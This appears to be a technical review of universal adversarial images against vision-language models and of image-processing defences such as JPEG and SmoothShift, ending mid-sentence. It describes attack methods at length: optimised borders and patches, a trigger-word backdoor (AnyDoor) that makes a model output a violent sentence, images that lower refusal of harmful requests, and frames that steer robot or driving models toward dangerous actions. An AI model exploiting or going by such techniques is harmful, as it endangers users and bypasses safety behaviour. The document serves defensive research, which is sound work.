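# Defending vision-language models against universal adversarial images, and testing the defences on borders, patches and scattered patches

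## What is a universal visual perturbation, and what must a defence prevent?

A universal visual perturbation is a single fixed pattern of pixel changes that, when added to almost any image, pushes a machine-learning model towards a wrong output or one an attacker has chosen. This report covers vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image together with text and respond with text or, in software agents and robots, with actions. Once an attacker has computed a universal pattern, anybody can add it to a new picture instantly, without having to compute a separate perturbation for each image.

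A universal perturbation is useful to attackers who do not control what surrounds their image. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who serves image advertisements on a web page that a model later processes, but does not control the other pictures on the page, their number or the user's question. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) adds hosted assistants, where a web address in the reply becomes a clickable link, and agents that act on screenshots, where a doctored banner could change the agent's next step. These scenarios come from research papers, not reports of incidents.

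### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that appears in much of this research, processes images in the usual way. *VISOR++* (Balakrishnan and Phute, 2025) gives its dimensions. Software first resizes the image to 336 by 336 pixels and normalises the colour values. The vision encoder (here CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions) divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of cells, each 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each of the 576 cells into a vector. Attention layers inside the encoder mix information between cells, so a change in one corner can alter the vectors for the rest of the image. A small two-layer network, the projection, converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors and the question as one sequence and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a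 time.

Other models process images differently. IDEFICS2 resizes them to 384 by 384 pixels, uses a different encoder and compresses the encoder's output into 64 vectors. Many VLMs that accept large images cut them into tiles and encode each tile separately, often along with a shrunken copy of the whole image.

Nearly all of this chain is differentiable, so one can calculate the gradient, which is how a tiny change in each pixel would shift the probability of any given answer. The usual image-resizing code breaks this calculation, so Balakrishnan and Phute rewrote that step to make it differentiable. Most of the attacks below start from this gradient.

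### One change for many images

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a change to an image $x$ chosen to make the model fail on $x+\delta$. The perturbation budget keeps the change small, most commonly by limiting the largest change per pixel, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 16/255$ means that no colour value changes by more than 16 steps. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that attacks with a limit of only 1/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy at recognising breeds in pet photographs from 87.4% to 1.0%. This kind of limit lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, whereas borders and patches, covered in the next section, allow large changes to a few pixels.

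The universal case goes back to Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. For an image classifier $k$ and a distribution $\mu$ of natural images, they looked for one vector $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[k(x+v)\ne k(x)\big] \ge r,$$

where $\xi$ is the budget and $r$ the share of images on which the label must change. They computed such vectors from 10,000 images for six networks of the time. With a limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the vectors changed the label on 77.8% to 93.7% of images that had played no part in the computation. Even 500 images, fewer than one for each class the network knew, gave a vector that fooled one of the networks on more than 30% of new pictures.

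For a VLM the attacker's aim becomes an average over more things:

$$\delta^\star = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,q,f}\big[L\big(f(x+\delta,q),\,y\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ ranges over images, $q$ over users' questions and $f$ over models; $y$ is the output the attacker wants, and the loss $L$ is small when the model produces it. An attacker may average over any of the three and hold the others fixed, and "universal" in a paper's title can refer to any of them. Liu and Lao draw a random question from a pool of 60 at each optimisation step, which makes the result universal over prompts. They also add up the losses of two to four VLMs, hoping the result will work on other models. VISOR++ is universal over prompts and over two models but not over images, because the attacker supplies the entire picture. A defence that stops one kind of universal attack may therefore not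 stop another.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent:

1. Start with an empty or random pattern.
2. Add it to a batch of training images, run the model with a selection of questions, and compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the pattern.
3. Move each colour value in the pattern by a small fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss.
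4. Clip every value that has passed the limit back to the limit (the "projection"), and return to step 2.

With step size $\alpha$, and with $\Pi$ for the clipping, one round is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

*Make Anything Match Your Target* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a step of 1/255, a limit of 16/255 and 300 rounds. A pixel can reach its limit after 16 steps in the same direction, and the remaining rounds search for a better arrangement of changes that are already at the limit.

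Whether a perturbation is universal depends on how many images it is optimised on. When Lu and colleagues optimised a perturbation on two images, it succeeded against GPT-4o in 95.0% of attempts with those images and 9.0% with new ones. With twenty training images, the success rate fell to 85.5% on those images and rose to 61.7% on new ones. Testing a defence on the attack's training images therefore does not measure how well it stops a universal attack.

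### Disrupting an answer and steering it

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues required only that the label change. This is called disruption, and any wrong answer counts as success. Steering means making the model give an answer or show a behaviour that the attacker chose beforehand.

LAMP is a disruption attack. Ishmam and colleagues lower the probability of the correct answer and add a term that draws the model's attention from the unperturbed images to the perturbed ones. A single perturbed advertisement can therefore degrade how the model handles the images around it.

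Liu and Lao measured how often a perturbation disrupts a model's answer and how often it steers the answer toward the attacker's target. They combined two published methods into one attack, applied it to seven photographs with seven target phrases, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open VLMs, with and without the perturbation. Using a string comparison, they found that 66.4% of the answers were disturbed. Content related to the attacker's target appeared in 0.756% of the pairs, and the target phrase itself appeared in two pairs. The disturbance rate varied widely between models. BLIP-2 showed no change in any of its 2,205 pairs, while the other three models changed in at least 99% of theirs.

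The tiny steering rate is specific to this attack. Its second stage converts a conspicuous attack image into faint noise, and Liu and Lao report that this conversion erases part of the payload. Lu and colleagues optimise the faint pattern directly and get much higher figures, though their targets are pictures rather than phrases. They compute one pattern for each of 100 target images, and count a success when a closed model's caption for the perturbed photograph is similar enough to its caption for the target. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker meets that goal, for their method (MCRMO-Attack) and for an earlier one that fits the perturbation to each image.

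| Attack | Test images | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack (per image) | used in the optimisation | 93.0% | 85.4% | 18.0% |
| FOA-Attack (per image) | new | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| MCRMO-Attack (universal) | used in the optimisation | 85.5% | 75.5% | 25.0% |
| MCRMO-Attack (universal) | new | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |

The per-image attack has almost no effect on a new photograph, while the universal one keeps most of its effect. "Similar enough" is a lenient standard, though. On new images, GPT-4o's caption contained at least one of three keywords for the target in 52.0% of cases, and all three in only 9.9%. An older universal method reached 38.0% on GPT-4o in the same test, so a defence tested only against older attacks may look better than it is.

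GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are no longer current, but there is evidence that perturbations still transfer to newer closed models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack apparently fits a perturbation to each pair of source and target images, so the result doesn't show how well a universal perturbation would work.

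VISOR++ uses images to change how a model behaves, rather than to make it produce particular content. Researchers can shift a language model's behaviour by adding a "steering vector" to its internal activations, typically the difference between the activations for two opposite responses. Balakrishnan and Phute optimise an image until it alone produces nearly the same activations as adding the vector would. They score a behaviour by the probability the model gives to the answer that shows it, relative to the opposite answer. For refusing harmful requests, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.643 with a neutral image. One image, optimised jointly for LLaVA-1.5 and IDEFICS2, lowered this to 0.353, and a second raised it to 0.799. The joint images had less effect on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, where the score fell only from 0.691 to 0.623.

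The adversarial image had little effect on closed models. Compared with a random image, it lowered GPT-4V's refusal rate by 0.026 and did not change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. On the two open models, accuracy across 14,000 unrelated exam questions differed by about 0.001 between the adversarial image and a random one, so a defender could not detect the attack by monitoring for a general drop in quality.

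### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, so he optimises the pattern on surrogates (open models that stand in for the target) and relies on it to transfer. Lu and colleagues, for example, optimise on public image encoders and then try the pattern on the closed models.

A grey-box attacker knows some but not all of a system's components, and here the known component is usually the vision encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) studies an attacker with full access to the encoder, which it calls white-box, and notes that the resulting images can be used against any system that relies on the same encoder. Since developers often build on public encoders, keeping the language model secret protects a system less than one might expect.

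An attacker may know the model without knowing the defence. In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker optimises the pattern on the undefended model and then runs it against the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs and optimises the pattern to work against the defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran this stricter test in 2016. They trained a network further on images that carried patterns from a pool of ten, then computed a new pattern against the retrained network. The share of fooled images fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. Replaying the ten old patterns would have shown mainly how well the network resisted those ten.

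### What a defence has to achieve

A defence must raise robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still answers correctly. It must also lose little accuracy on unattacked images. If the attacker wants a particular response, the attack still fails when the defended model gives a different wrong answer.

Robustness to attack comes at the expense of accuracy on clean images in the figures that Fu and Zhang collect for CLIP as a classifier, with per-image perturbations of at most 1/255. TeCoA, which retrains the encoder on attacked images, raises robust accuracy on the pet photographs from 1.0% to 38.4% but lowers clean accuracy from 87.4% to 62.1%. On a set of car models, it gains 8.8 points under attack and loses 31.1 points without one. If every error counts the same, TeCoA reduces total errors only when attackers alter more than about 40% of the pet images or 78% of the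 car images. Few services face attacks that often. But some errors do more harm than others, and an agent that sends money to the wrong account once may do more harm than one that misnames a great many cars.

Some methods seem to avoid the trade-off entirely. COLA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses the text labels to correct the image's vector, reaches 87.9% clean accuracy and 77.2% robust accuracy on the same pet images. Fu and Zhang describe the attack behind these numbers as ten-step projected gradient descent, but do not say whether it was adapted to each defence. Until that is known, it is safest to treat the 77.2% as robustness to an attack that did not account for the defence.

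## How do borders, patches and scattered patches differ from faint noise over the whole image?

Faint noise, which changes each pixel only slightly, suits an attacker who can alter the whole image and wants nobody to notice. An attacker who serves one advertisement on a web page controls only part of what the model receives, but can use any colours in that part because nobody has an original to compare it with.

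### The mask

The layout is the set of pixels the attacker may change. Researchers write it as a mask $M$, an array the size of the image with a 1 for every pixel in the layout and a 0 everywhere else. With $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the attacked image is

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot\delta.$$

The attacked image keeps the original picture $x$ where $M$ is 0 and shows the pattern $\delta$ where $M$ is 1. The ones form a thin frame along the edges for a border, one connected region for a patch, and several small regions for scattered patches.

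Faint noise doesn't fit this formula, since a mask of ones would replace the whole picture. It needs the additive form $x+\delta$, with a limit on how much each pixel can change. Some of the attacks below use a mixture, $x + M\odot\delta$, which adds the pattern inside the mask. When a universal pattern replaces the masked pixels, they are identical in every attacked image, but when it is added to them, they still vary with the photograph underneath.

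Faint noise and a border may change an image by similar total amounts. In a 336 by 336 image, noise with a limit of 16/255 can change each of the 112,896 pixels by up to 16 steps, or about 1.8 million steps in each colour channel. A border 6 pixels wide can change 7,920 pixels by up to 255 steps, or about 2.0 million (though a tester could match the totals in other ways). The border leaves 93% of the pixels clean, so a defender who found it would still have most of the photograph to work with. With faint noise, the defender can't count on any pixel being clean, but the change in each one is weak.

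### Pixels and cells

The vision encoder processes an image in cells, so the number of cells an attacker can alter depends on the layout of the altered pixels as well as how many there are. The table compares layouts of nearly equal area on LLaVA-1.5's grid of 576 cells, each 14 by 14 pixels.

| Layout | Pixels changed | Cells touched | Cells wholly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel border | 7,920 (7.0%) | 92 | 0 |
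| One 89×89 square | 7,921 (7.0%) | 49 to 64 | 25 to 36 |
| 40 squares of 14×14, aligned with the grid | 7,840 (6.9%) | 40 | 40 |
| 40 squares of 14×14, out of line with the grid | 7,840 (6.9%) | up to 160 | 0 |

The border touches the outer ring of the grid, which has $24^2-22^2=92$ cells. In a typical edge cell, the border covers only 84 of the 196 pixels, and the rest still show the photograph. The large square spans seven or eight cells in each direction, depending on where it starts.

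The attacker has some direct influence over the encoder's starting vector for any cell that is partly covered, and full influence if the whole cell is covered, whatever the photograph shows. Attention then spreads that influence to the other cells, so the effect of a border, patch or set of scattered patches soon extends beyond the area it covers.

If the forty aligned squares shift by even one pixel, the attacker no longer has complete control of any cell. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) prepared for this kind of uncertainty by placing a "moving patch" at a new random position in each training image and again at test time, so the pattern could not depend on one alignment. The counts also change with the model. If a model cuts a large image into a three-by-three grid of tiles, the middle tile contains no part of a border, though a shrunken copy of the whole image would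 still include the border.

### The first comparison of layouts

Universal borders and corner patches for VLMs date from at least 2024. In *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Pang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind MCRMO-Attack, tried three layouts on LLaVA-1.5, using the same method for each. Under their attack, AnyDoor, the model should produce a fixed violent sentence when the user's question contains the word "SUDO", and answer normally otherwise. They optimised each pattern on 40 image-question pairs and tested it on 200 others. The table gives the share of triggered answers that matched the sentence exactly, for two sets of real photographs (VQAv2 and SVIT) and one of generated images.

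| Layout | VQAv2 | SVIT | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, limit 32/255 | 52.5% | 61.5% | 72.5% |
| Whole image, limit 48/255 | 56.5% | 77.5% | 90.5% |
| Four 32×32 corners (4,096 pixels) | 3.0% | 65.0% | 85.0% |
| Four 48×48 corners (9,216 pixels) | 87.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| 6-pixel border | 89.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% |

The border beat whole-image noise on all three sets, even when the noise had three times the usual limit of 16/255. The larger corners did about as well as the border. The smaller corners almost always failed on VQAv2, but the same size reached 50.5% when Lu and colleagues optimised on 80 pairs instead of 40. Success on VQAv2 fell when they widened the corners from 48 to 56 pixels. A tester who tries only one patch size and one training set could easily misjudge a layout.

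### One border, several outputs

AnyDoor's pattern produces one sentence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Router*, wanted a single pattern that produces different outputs for different pictures. They considered a model that controls a car or a robot and judges each camera image with no memory of the last one. The attacker would want one fixed frame to make the model output "accelerate" at a red light and another dangerous action at a roundabout.

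Their main comparison is between a 6-pixel-wide frame (7,056 pixels) and four 20 by 20 squares in the corners (1,600 pixels in total). The frame's pixel count fits a 300 by 300 image, so the frame would cover 7.8% of the image and the squares 1.8%. They tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. They took several classes of photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and for each class chose a target word and optimised the pattern on 50 photographs. An attack succeeds if the model outputs exactly the target word when asked to describe a new photograph from the class.

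With two targets, the frame succeeded on 95% of new photographs for LLaVA, 93% for Qwen and 98% for InternVL3. With five targets, these rates fell to 63%, 66% and 80%. The corners did about as well as the frame with two targets, at 88%, 98% and 100%. With five, they did much worse than the frame on LLaVA (49%) and Qwen (45%), and slightly better on InternVL3 (82%). With nine targets, the frame still succeeded on 42% of new photographs for LLaVA and 31% for Qwen.

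Li and colleagues then varied the size of each layout. The table shows success on new photographs with two targets and with eight. Pixel counts for all but the two default sizes are calculated for a 300 by 300 image.

| Layout | Pixels | LLaVA, 2 / 8 targets | Qwen, 2 / 8 targets | InternVL3, 2 / 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, 4 pixels | 4,736 | 53% / 22% | 63% / 16% | 90% / 29% |
| Frame, 6 pixels | 7,056 | 85% / 41% | 93% / 26% | 98% / 61% |
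| Frame, 8 pixels | 9,344 | 93% / 56% | 100% / 43% | 100% / 59% |
| Corners, 20×20 | 1,600 | 88% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 100% / 49% |
| Corners, 30×30 | 3,600 | 100% / 37% | 90% / 33% | 100% / 54% |
| Corners, 40×40 | 6,400 | 100% / 51% | 98% / 58% | 100% / 69% |

Li and colleagues attribute the collapse of the small corners to capacity, since a pattern with fewer pixels has less room to encode several mappings. But pixel count can't be the whole explanation, because the 40 by 40 corners have fewer pixels than the 6-pixel frame and still did better on all three models, and also with four and six targets. A possible reason, which Li and colleagues did not test, is that squares of this size cover several cells completely, while every cell a thin frame touches also contains part of the photograph.

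The 6-pixel frame with two targets on LLaVA scores 95% in one of the paper's tables and 85% in another, so a ten-point gap between two layouts may mean little. But the larger corners scored higher than the frame in all twelve comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. In AnyDoor's results, large corners and the border did equally well, which at least doesn't contradict that pattern. A border therefore isn't necessarily the hardest confined layout to stop.

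All of these figures come from one fixed request, "Describe this image". In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues optimised on 50 differently worded prompts and tested on ten new ones. On Qwen and InternVL3, the frame succeeded in 74% of cases on average and the corners in 94%, although the corners use less than a quarter as many pixels. On LLaVA, success across both layouts was 14%. Li and colleagues suggest that the two newer models are more exposed because their developers trained the encoder and the language model together, whereas LLaVA's developers left the encoder frozen. This is a guess, because the comparison covers only three models and they differ in many other ways.

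The team also built a set of video frames from cars and robot arms, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose a dangerous action for each situation. The attack's success rate on test frames averaged 72% for robots, with two targets, and 62% for driving, with five. Each situation consists of ten similar frames from one video, half for optimisation and half for testing. The test frames show the same scene a moment earlier or later, so the results do not measure how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar road.

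#### A shift and a deflection

How can one fixed pattern have different effects on different pictures? Li and colleagues approximate the encoder $\phi$ by its value and slope at the pattern itself:

$$\phi(x+\delta)\approx\phi(\delta)+J_\delta\,x,$$

where $J_\delta$ is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's output at $\delta$. They call the first term the dominant shift. It is the same for every picture, and it moves all attacked images into a distant region of the encoder's output space. The second term, the semantic deflection, depends on the content of the picture and pushes each class towards its own target.

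This also gives a rough limit on the attack. Suppose the encoder can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of $L$. If two targets are more than $L$ times as far apart as the two pictures, no single pattern can send both pictures to their targets. Nearly identical pictures are therefore the hardest to send to different targets.

The approximation treats the photograph as a small addition to the pattern, although the photograph supplies more than 90% of the pixels. Li and colleagues accept that the limit isn't exact, but their measurements on LLaVA support the general idea. Features from attacked images formed a cluster well away from those from clean images, with a sub-cluster for each class, and the features of the pattern on an all-black image fell in the middle of the attacked cluster.

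#### What the experiment leaves open

Li and colleagues used digital images, had full access to each model's weights, and tested no defences. Their pseudocode limits the values of the pattern but not the sum of pattern and photograph. Anyone who repeats the attack should save the results as ordinary image files before measuring success, so that every pixel has a valid value.

The study also gives a new example of an older attack making models look robust. When Li and colleagues applied the optimisation method from *Image Hijacks* to the frame with two targets, it never succeeded on LLaVA or Qwen, though it succeeded 83% of the time on InternVL3. Most of the improvement over that method came from optimising the pattern in the normalised colour values that the model receives.

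### Scattered cells, regions and pixels

In *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026), the attacker changes a few whole cells of the image, each 16 by 16 pixels in a 384 by 384 image. The target is BLIP, a captioning model. (Parekh counts 577 "patches", presumably the 576 cells plus a summary vector that encoders of this type add.) The attack first runs the model on a batch of images and finds the cells that most often receive the most attention. It then uses those positions for all images and optimises the pixels inside them until the model produces the chosen caption.

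Parekh made each pattern from 20 photographs and tested it on 50 from a different collection. For eleven ordinary target words, average success was 52% with three cells, 84% with five and 94% with seven, which cover 1.2% of the image. With three cells, success varied greatly by word, with 80% for "bottle" and 10% for "wires".

A second version of the attack scatters single pixels across the image. For the target "balloon", 30,000 scattered pixels gave 76% success, while three cells totalling 768 pixels gave 78%. Whole cells seem to need far fewer pixels for a similar success rate, at least on this encoder. BLIP dates from 2022 and Parekh had full access to it, so the success rates themselves may not carry over to current models.

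HardPatch, from Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, needs no access to the weights. The attacker sees only the model's written reply, and proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid of regions.
2. Blank out each region in turn and measure how much the reply changes.
3. Fill the region that matters most with random noise.
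4. Try many small random changes to the noise, and move it in the average direction of those that bring the reply closer to the target.
5. If the reply is still not close enough, go on to the next region, up to a maximum of four.

Four regions cover 8.2% of the image, slightly more than the 6-pixel border in the worked example. Ai and colleagues mostly report how similar the reply is to the target text, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than how often the attack succeeds. For LLaVA-1.5's captions, similarity rose from 0.479 on clean images to 0.634 with one region and 0.841 with four. Blanking the regions without adding the optimised noise had little effect, so the attack does not work simply by hiding part of the picture.

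These results are for patterns fitted to one image at a time. When Ai and colleagues used the same regions and the same noise for every image, the attack needed more queries and ended with lower similarity to the target. They attribute this to the sensitive regions lying in different places in different images. They also chose the regions by averaging over the whole test set and optimised the noise against all of its images, so the universal result doesn't measure success on new images.

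It is unclear how many queries the attack needs. The stated settings are 100 rounds per region with 200 random changes per round, which would mean up to 20,000 queries for a single region, but the paper's comparison gives a typical total of 100 to 300. A service that limits queries could probably stop an attacker who needs 20,000, but not one who needs 100 to 300.

Thin lines are another way to scatter a pattern. In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) allow changes only along two crossing diagonals, a total of 1,532 pixels, or 1.04% of a 384 by 384 image. An X drawn from corner to corner would pass through about 48 of 576 cells. The attack isn't universal, because the pattern is fit to each image separately, but it shows how little of an image an attacker may need to change.

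They optimised the X on CLIP-type encoders and then showed the images to six VLMs. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about the pictures, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 68.0% to 47.5%, and that of one version of BLIP-2 fell from 63.0% to 18.8%. The attack almost always failed to steer the VLMs towards a chosen output. On 214 suitable images, it pushed the encoder to the chosen category 82.7% of the time, but the category never appeared in BLIP-2's captions, and LLaVA-1.6 gave a chosen answer on only nine images.

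The attack pushed the encoder to its target on 83.4% of images when its pixels formed an X, and on 94.4% when the same number of pixels were placed wherever the gradient was largest. A defence that works against one fixed shape may therefore do worse against an attacker who can choose the pixels freely.

### Three meanings of "stealthy"

Papers on these attacks often call them stealthy or imperceptible, and the words can mean several things.

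The first meaning is that a person can't see the change. A limit of a few steps per pixel is meant to guarantee this, but confined patterns usually drop that limit. The abstract of *XSPA* calls the X imperceptible, but each pixel may change by up to a quarter of the colour range, about 64 steps out of 255. Hu and colleagues found that the X did better than the freely placed pixels on two standard measures of image quality that compare structure and learned features, and worse on two that add up pixel errors. GPT-4o rated the attacked images between 2.71 and 2.89 for naturalness on a four-point scale, against 3.65 for clean ones. The paper's appendix is more careful than its abstract. It describes the attack as sparse, reports that studies with human viewers are incomplete, and does not treat the attack's success as evidence that the change is invisible.

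Ai and colleagues argue that a few noisy regions are less noticeable overall than noise across the whole picture, because most of the image is unchanged. In their experiments, whole-image noise needed a limit of 64/255 to match HardPatch, and noise that strong is easy to see. This shows that the patches disturb less of the picture, but viewers may still notice them, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can stand out locally.

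The second meaning is that a person sees the pattern but doesn't find it suspicious. A strip of coloured noise around a photograph is visible, but someone may mistake it for a decorative frame, or mistake a doctored banner for an ordinary advertisement. Pixel error doesn't measure this, so a tester would have to show people the images and ask whether anything looks wrong. Ai and colleagues leave patches that blend in with their surroundings to future work.

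The third meaning is that a program fails to flag the pattern. This depends on the program, and some attackers optimise a patch to evade the detector as well as to fool the model. It doesn't depend on whether people notice the pattern. A detector that looks for small areas of intense detail might catch a patch that a person would dismiss as a sticker, but miss faint noise spread evenly over the image.

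AnyDoor is hard to notice for a different reason. Without the trigger word, the model's answers under a 6-pixel border stayed fairly close to its usual ones. On VQAv2, they scored 73.1 on a measure of shared wording where 100 means identical. A tester who asked ordinary questions about the attacked images would see slightly different wording and might never see the violent sentence.

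## Can simple image processing break the perturbation?

An attacker creates a faint pattern by making hundreds of small corrections to exact pixel values. A defender can disrupt those values by slightly altering every incoming image before the model processes it. Ordinary image software does this quickly, and the defender doesn't have to retrain the model or know anything about the attack.

Using simple image processing as a defence comes from work on image classifiers. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes JPEG compression as a defence that recovers more accuracy on attacked images as the compression increases, though heavy compression also distorts the image and causes new errors. VLMs face the same trade-off, and compression does the most damage to images that contain text.

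### What each operation does to faint noise

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the amount of each wave to a multiple of an interval $Q$, which is generally larger for finer waves and for lower quality settings. Suppose a clean block contains an amount $c$ of some wave, $r$ is the distance from $c$ to the nearest multiple of $Q$, and the perturbation changes $c$ by $d$. Whenever

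$$|d| < Q/2 - |r|,$$

rounding gives the same result with the perturbation as without it. At quality 75, the standard brightness intervals run from 5 for some broad waves to about 60 for some of the finest. A change of 8 therefore often vanishes among the fine waves and survives among the broad ones. JPEG software also usually stores colour at half the resolution of brightness, which averages out colour differences between neighbouring pixels.

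*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this condition to predict how much of a perturbation JPEG would remove. The prediction correlated only weakly with the model's accuracy under attack. The rank correlation was 0.19 on photographs containing text and 0.26 on web-shop pages, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so complete removal explains only part of JPEG's effect.

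Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Three bits allow eight levels, about 36 steps apart. A perturbation of 8 steps then disappears in most pixels, but it pushes about 22% of them across a rounding boundary and changes those by 36 steps. The average change is as large as before, which may be why this operation protects so little in the tests below.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A 3 by 3 Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces a fine checkerboard to about 1% of its strength and random pixel noise to about 35%, but it hardly affects a pattern that varies over tens of pixels. Added noise leaves the attacker's pattern in place but covers it with random changes of a similar size, so the pattern's careful arrangement has less effect.

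Resizing and shifting can leave the pattern visible and still spoil it, because they change how its pixels line up with the encoder's cells.

### SmoothShift

In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) used cyclic shifts to isolate the effect of alignment. These shifts move the whole picture and bring pixels that leave one edge back in at the opposite edge, without changing any pixel values. In their example from LLaVA-1.5, whose cells are 14 pixels wide, a 3-pixel shift restored the correct answer and a 14-pixel shift did not.

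The same thing happened across a larger set of questions, and also on Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5. Most shifts weakened the attack substantially, but accuracy under attack dipped sharply at shifts of one and two cell widths. A 3-pixel shift gives every cell a different set of pixels, but a shift of exactly one cell width moves each cell's contents intact into the next cell. The encoder's first step applies the same weights to every cell, so it then computes much the same vectors in new places.

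The defence built on this finding takes three steps for each image:

1. Pick a smoothing filter and its strength at random, and apply it.
2. Pick a cyclic shift, a rotation or a change of scale at random, and apply that to the smoothed image.
3. Pass the result to the VLM.

In symbols, $\Phi(u)=T_\beta(S_\alpha(u))$, where $u$ is the incoming image, $S$ the smoothing filter, $T$ the spatial transformation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ their settings. There are three smoothing filters. Bilateral filtering averages neighbouring pixels and gives more weight to those that are close and similar in colour. Guided filtering smooths strongly where the neighbourhood is nearly uniform and weakly where it varies a lot. Local similarity averaging leaves out any neighbour whose value differs from the centre pixel's by more than a threshold. All three remove faint texture and keep strong edges.

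For the main test, Chen and colleagues used a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, without adapting the attack to the defence. They attacked 500 images from each collection, with up to five rounds of 100 updates per image. They scored captions for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with CIDEr, which compares each caption with several that people wrote and can exceed 100. On clean images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 115.13 without SmoothShift and 114.25 with it. Adversarial noise of at most 4/255 cut the undefended score to 14.95, and SmoothShift raised it to 101.94.

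#### The cost of reading blurred text

TextVQA is harder for this kind of defence because its questions depend on reading words in a photograph. The table gives accuracy with SmoothShift and with four older input transformations, on clean images and on images with noise of at most 4/255. Total variation minimisation rebuilds the image with less variation between neighbouring pixels, frequency compression discards detail in the frequency domain, and BaRT applies a random series of distortions.

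| Defence | LLaVA-1.5, clean / attacked | Qwen3.5, clean / attacked | InternVL3.5, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% / 10.9% | 71.1% / 4.4% | 76.5% / 18.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 48.0% / 16.3% | 70.4% / 11.5% | 76.4% / 25.1% |
| Total variation minimisation | 46.3% / 33.6% | 68.4% / 50.3% | 75.7% / 52.9% |
| Frequency compression | 35.7% / 29.0% | 54.9% / 45.0% | 69.3% / 47.0% |
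| BaRT | 44.5% / 23.3% | 65.7% / 32.7% | 74.8% / 40.7% |
| SmoothShift | 45.8% / 42.4% | 66.9% / 56.2% | 74.9% / 67.2% |

Frequency compression lowers Qwen3.5's score by about 16 points on clean TextVQA images but by only 2 points on VQAv2, where most questions don't require reading. Letters consist of thin strokes with sharp edges, and compression removes that kind of detail. Bit-depth reduction has almost no effect on clean scores but provides very little protection against the perturbation.

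If every error counts the same, SmoothShift would reduce total errors on LLaVA-1.5 once attackers alter roughly 8% of text images. Frequency compression would do so only once they alter about 42%. A defender who tests only on captions would miss this difference, because frequency compression does not measurably worsen results on clean COCO images.

Attackers also seem to do best when they change the lettering. Lin and colleagues confined noise of at most 8/255 to the strokes of the text in a photograph, and the attack succeeded on 25 of 50 images. When they moved the same area of noise to places without text, it succeeded on about 5% of 21 images. A defender therefore can't avoid degrading the important parts of an image by processing only the rest.

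#### Stronger noise and an informed attacker

Most of SmoothShift's protection comes from the spatial step. With noise of 4/255, LLaVA-1.5 answered 40.4% of the TextVQA questions correctly with the spatial step alone, 29.2% with smoothing alone and 42.4% with both.

SmoothShift protects the model less as the noise gets stronger. TextVQA accuracy with SmoothShift fell to 34.3% at 16/255, the usual limit for universal perturbations, and to 24.2% at 32/255. The COCO score fell to 83.47 and then to 61.88. SmoothShift still helped a good deal, because the undefended model scored only 4.1% and 2.2% on TextVQA at these levels. Total variation minimisation, which did fairly well at 4/255, scored only 4.0% on TextVQA at 32/255.

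Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. Noise optimised for one particular shift worked best if the defender happened to use that shift, and generally less well otherwise. In a stricter test on TextVQA, the attacker partly defeated SmoothShift by computing gradients through the defence and averaging them over random choices of filter and transformation. Accuracy stayed above that of the undefended model, but it generally kept falling as the attacker averaged over more samples, so an attacker may be able to push it below the lowest value they measured.

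All of these experiments use noise over the whole image, and the main ones fit the noise to each image separately. They include no borders or patches. A universal attacker already averages over images $x$ and questions $q$, and could simply add the defender's random transformations $t$ to the list:

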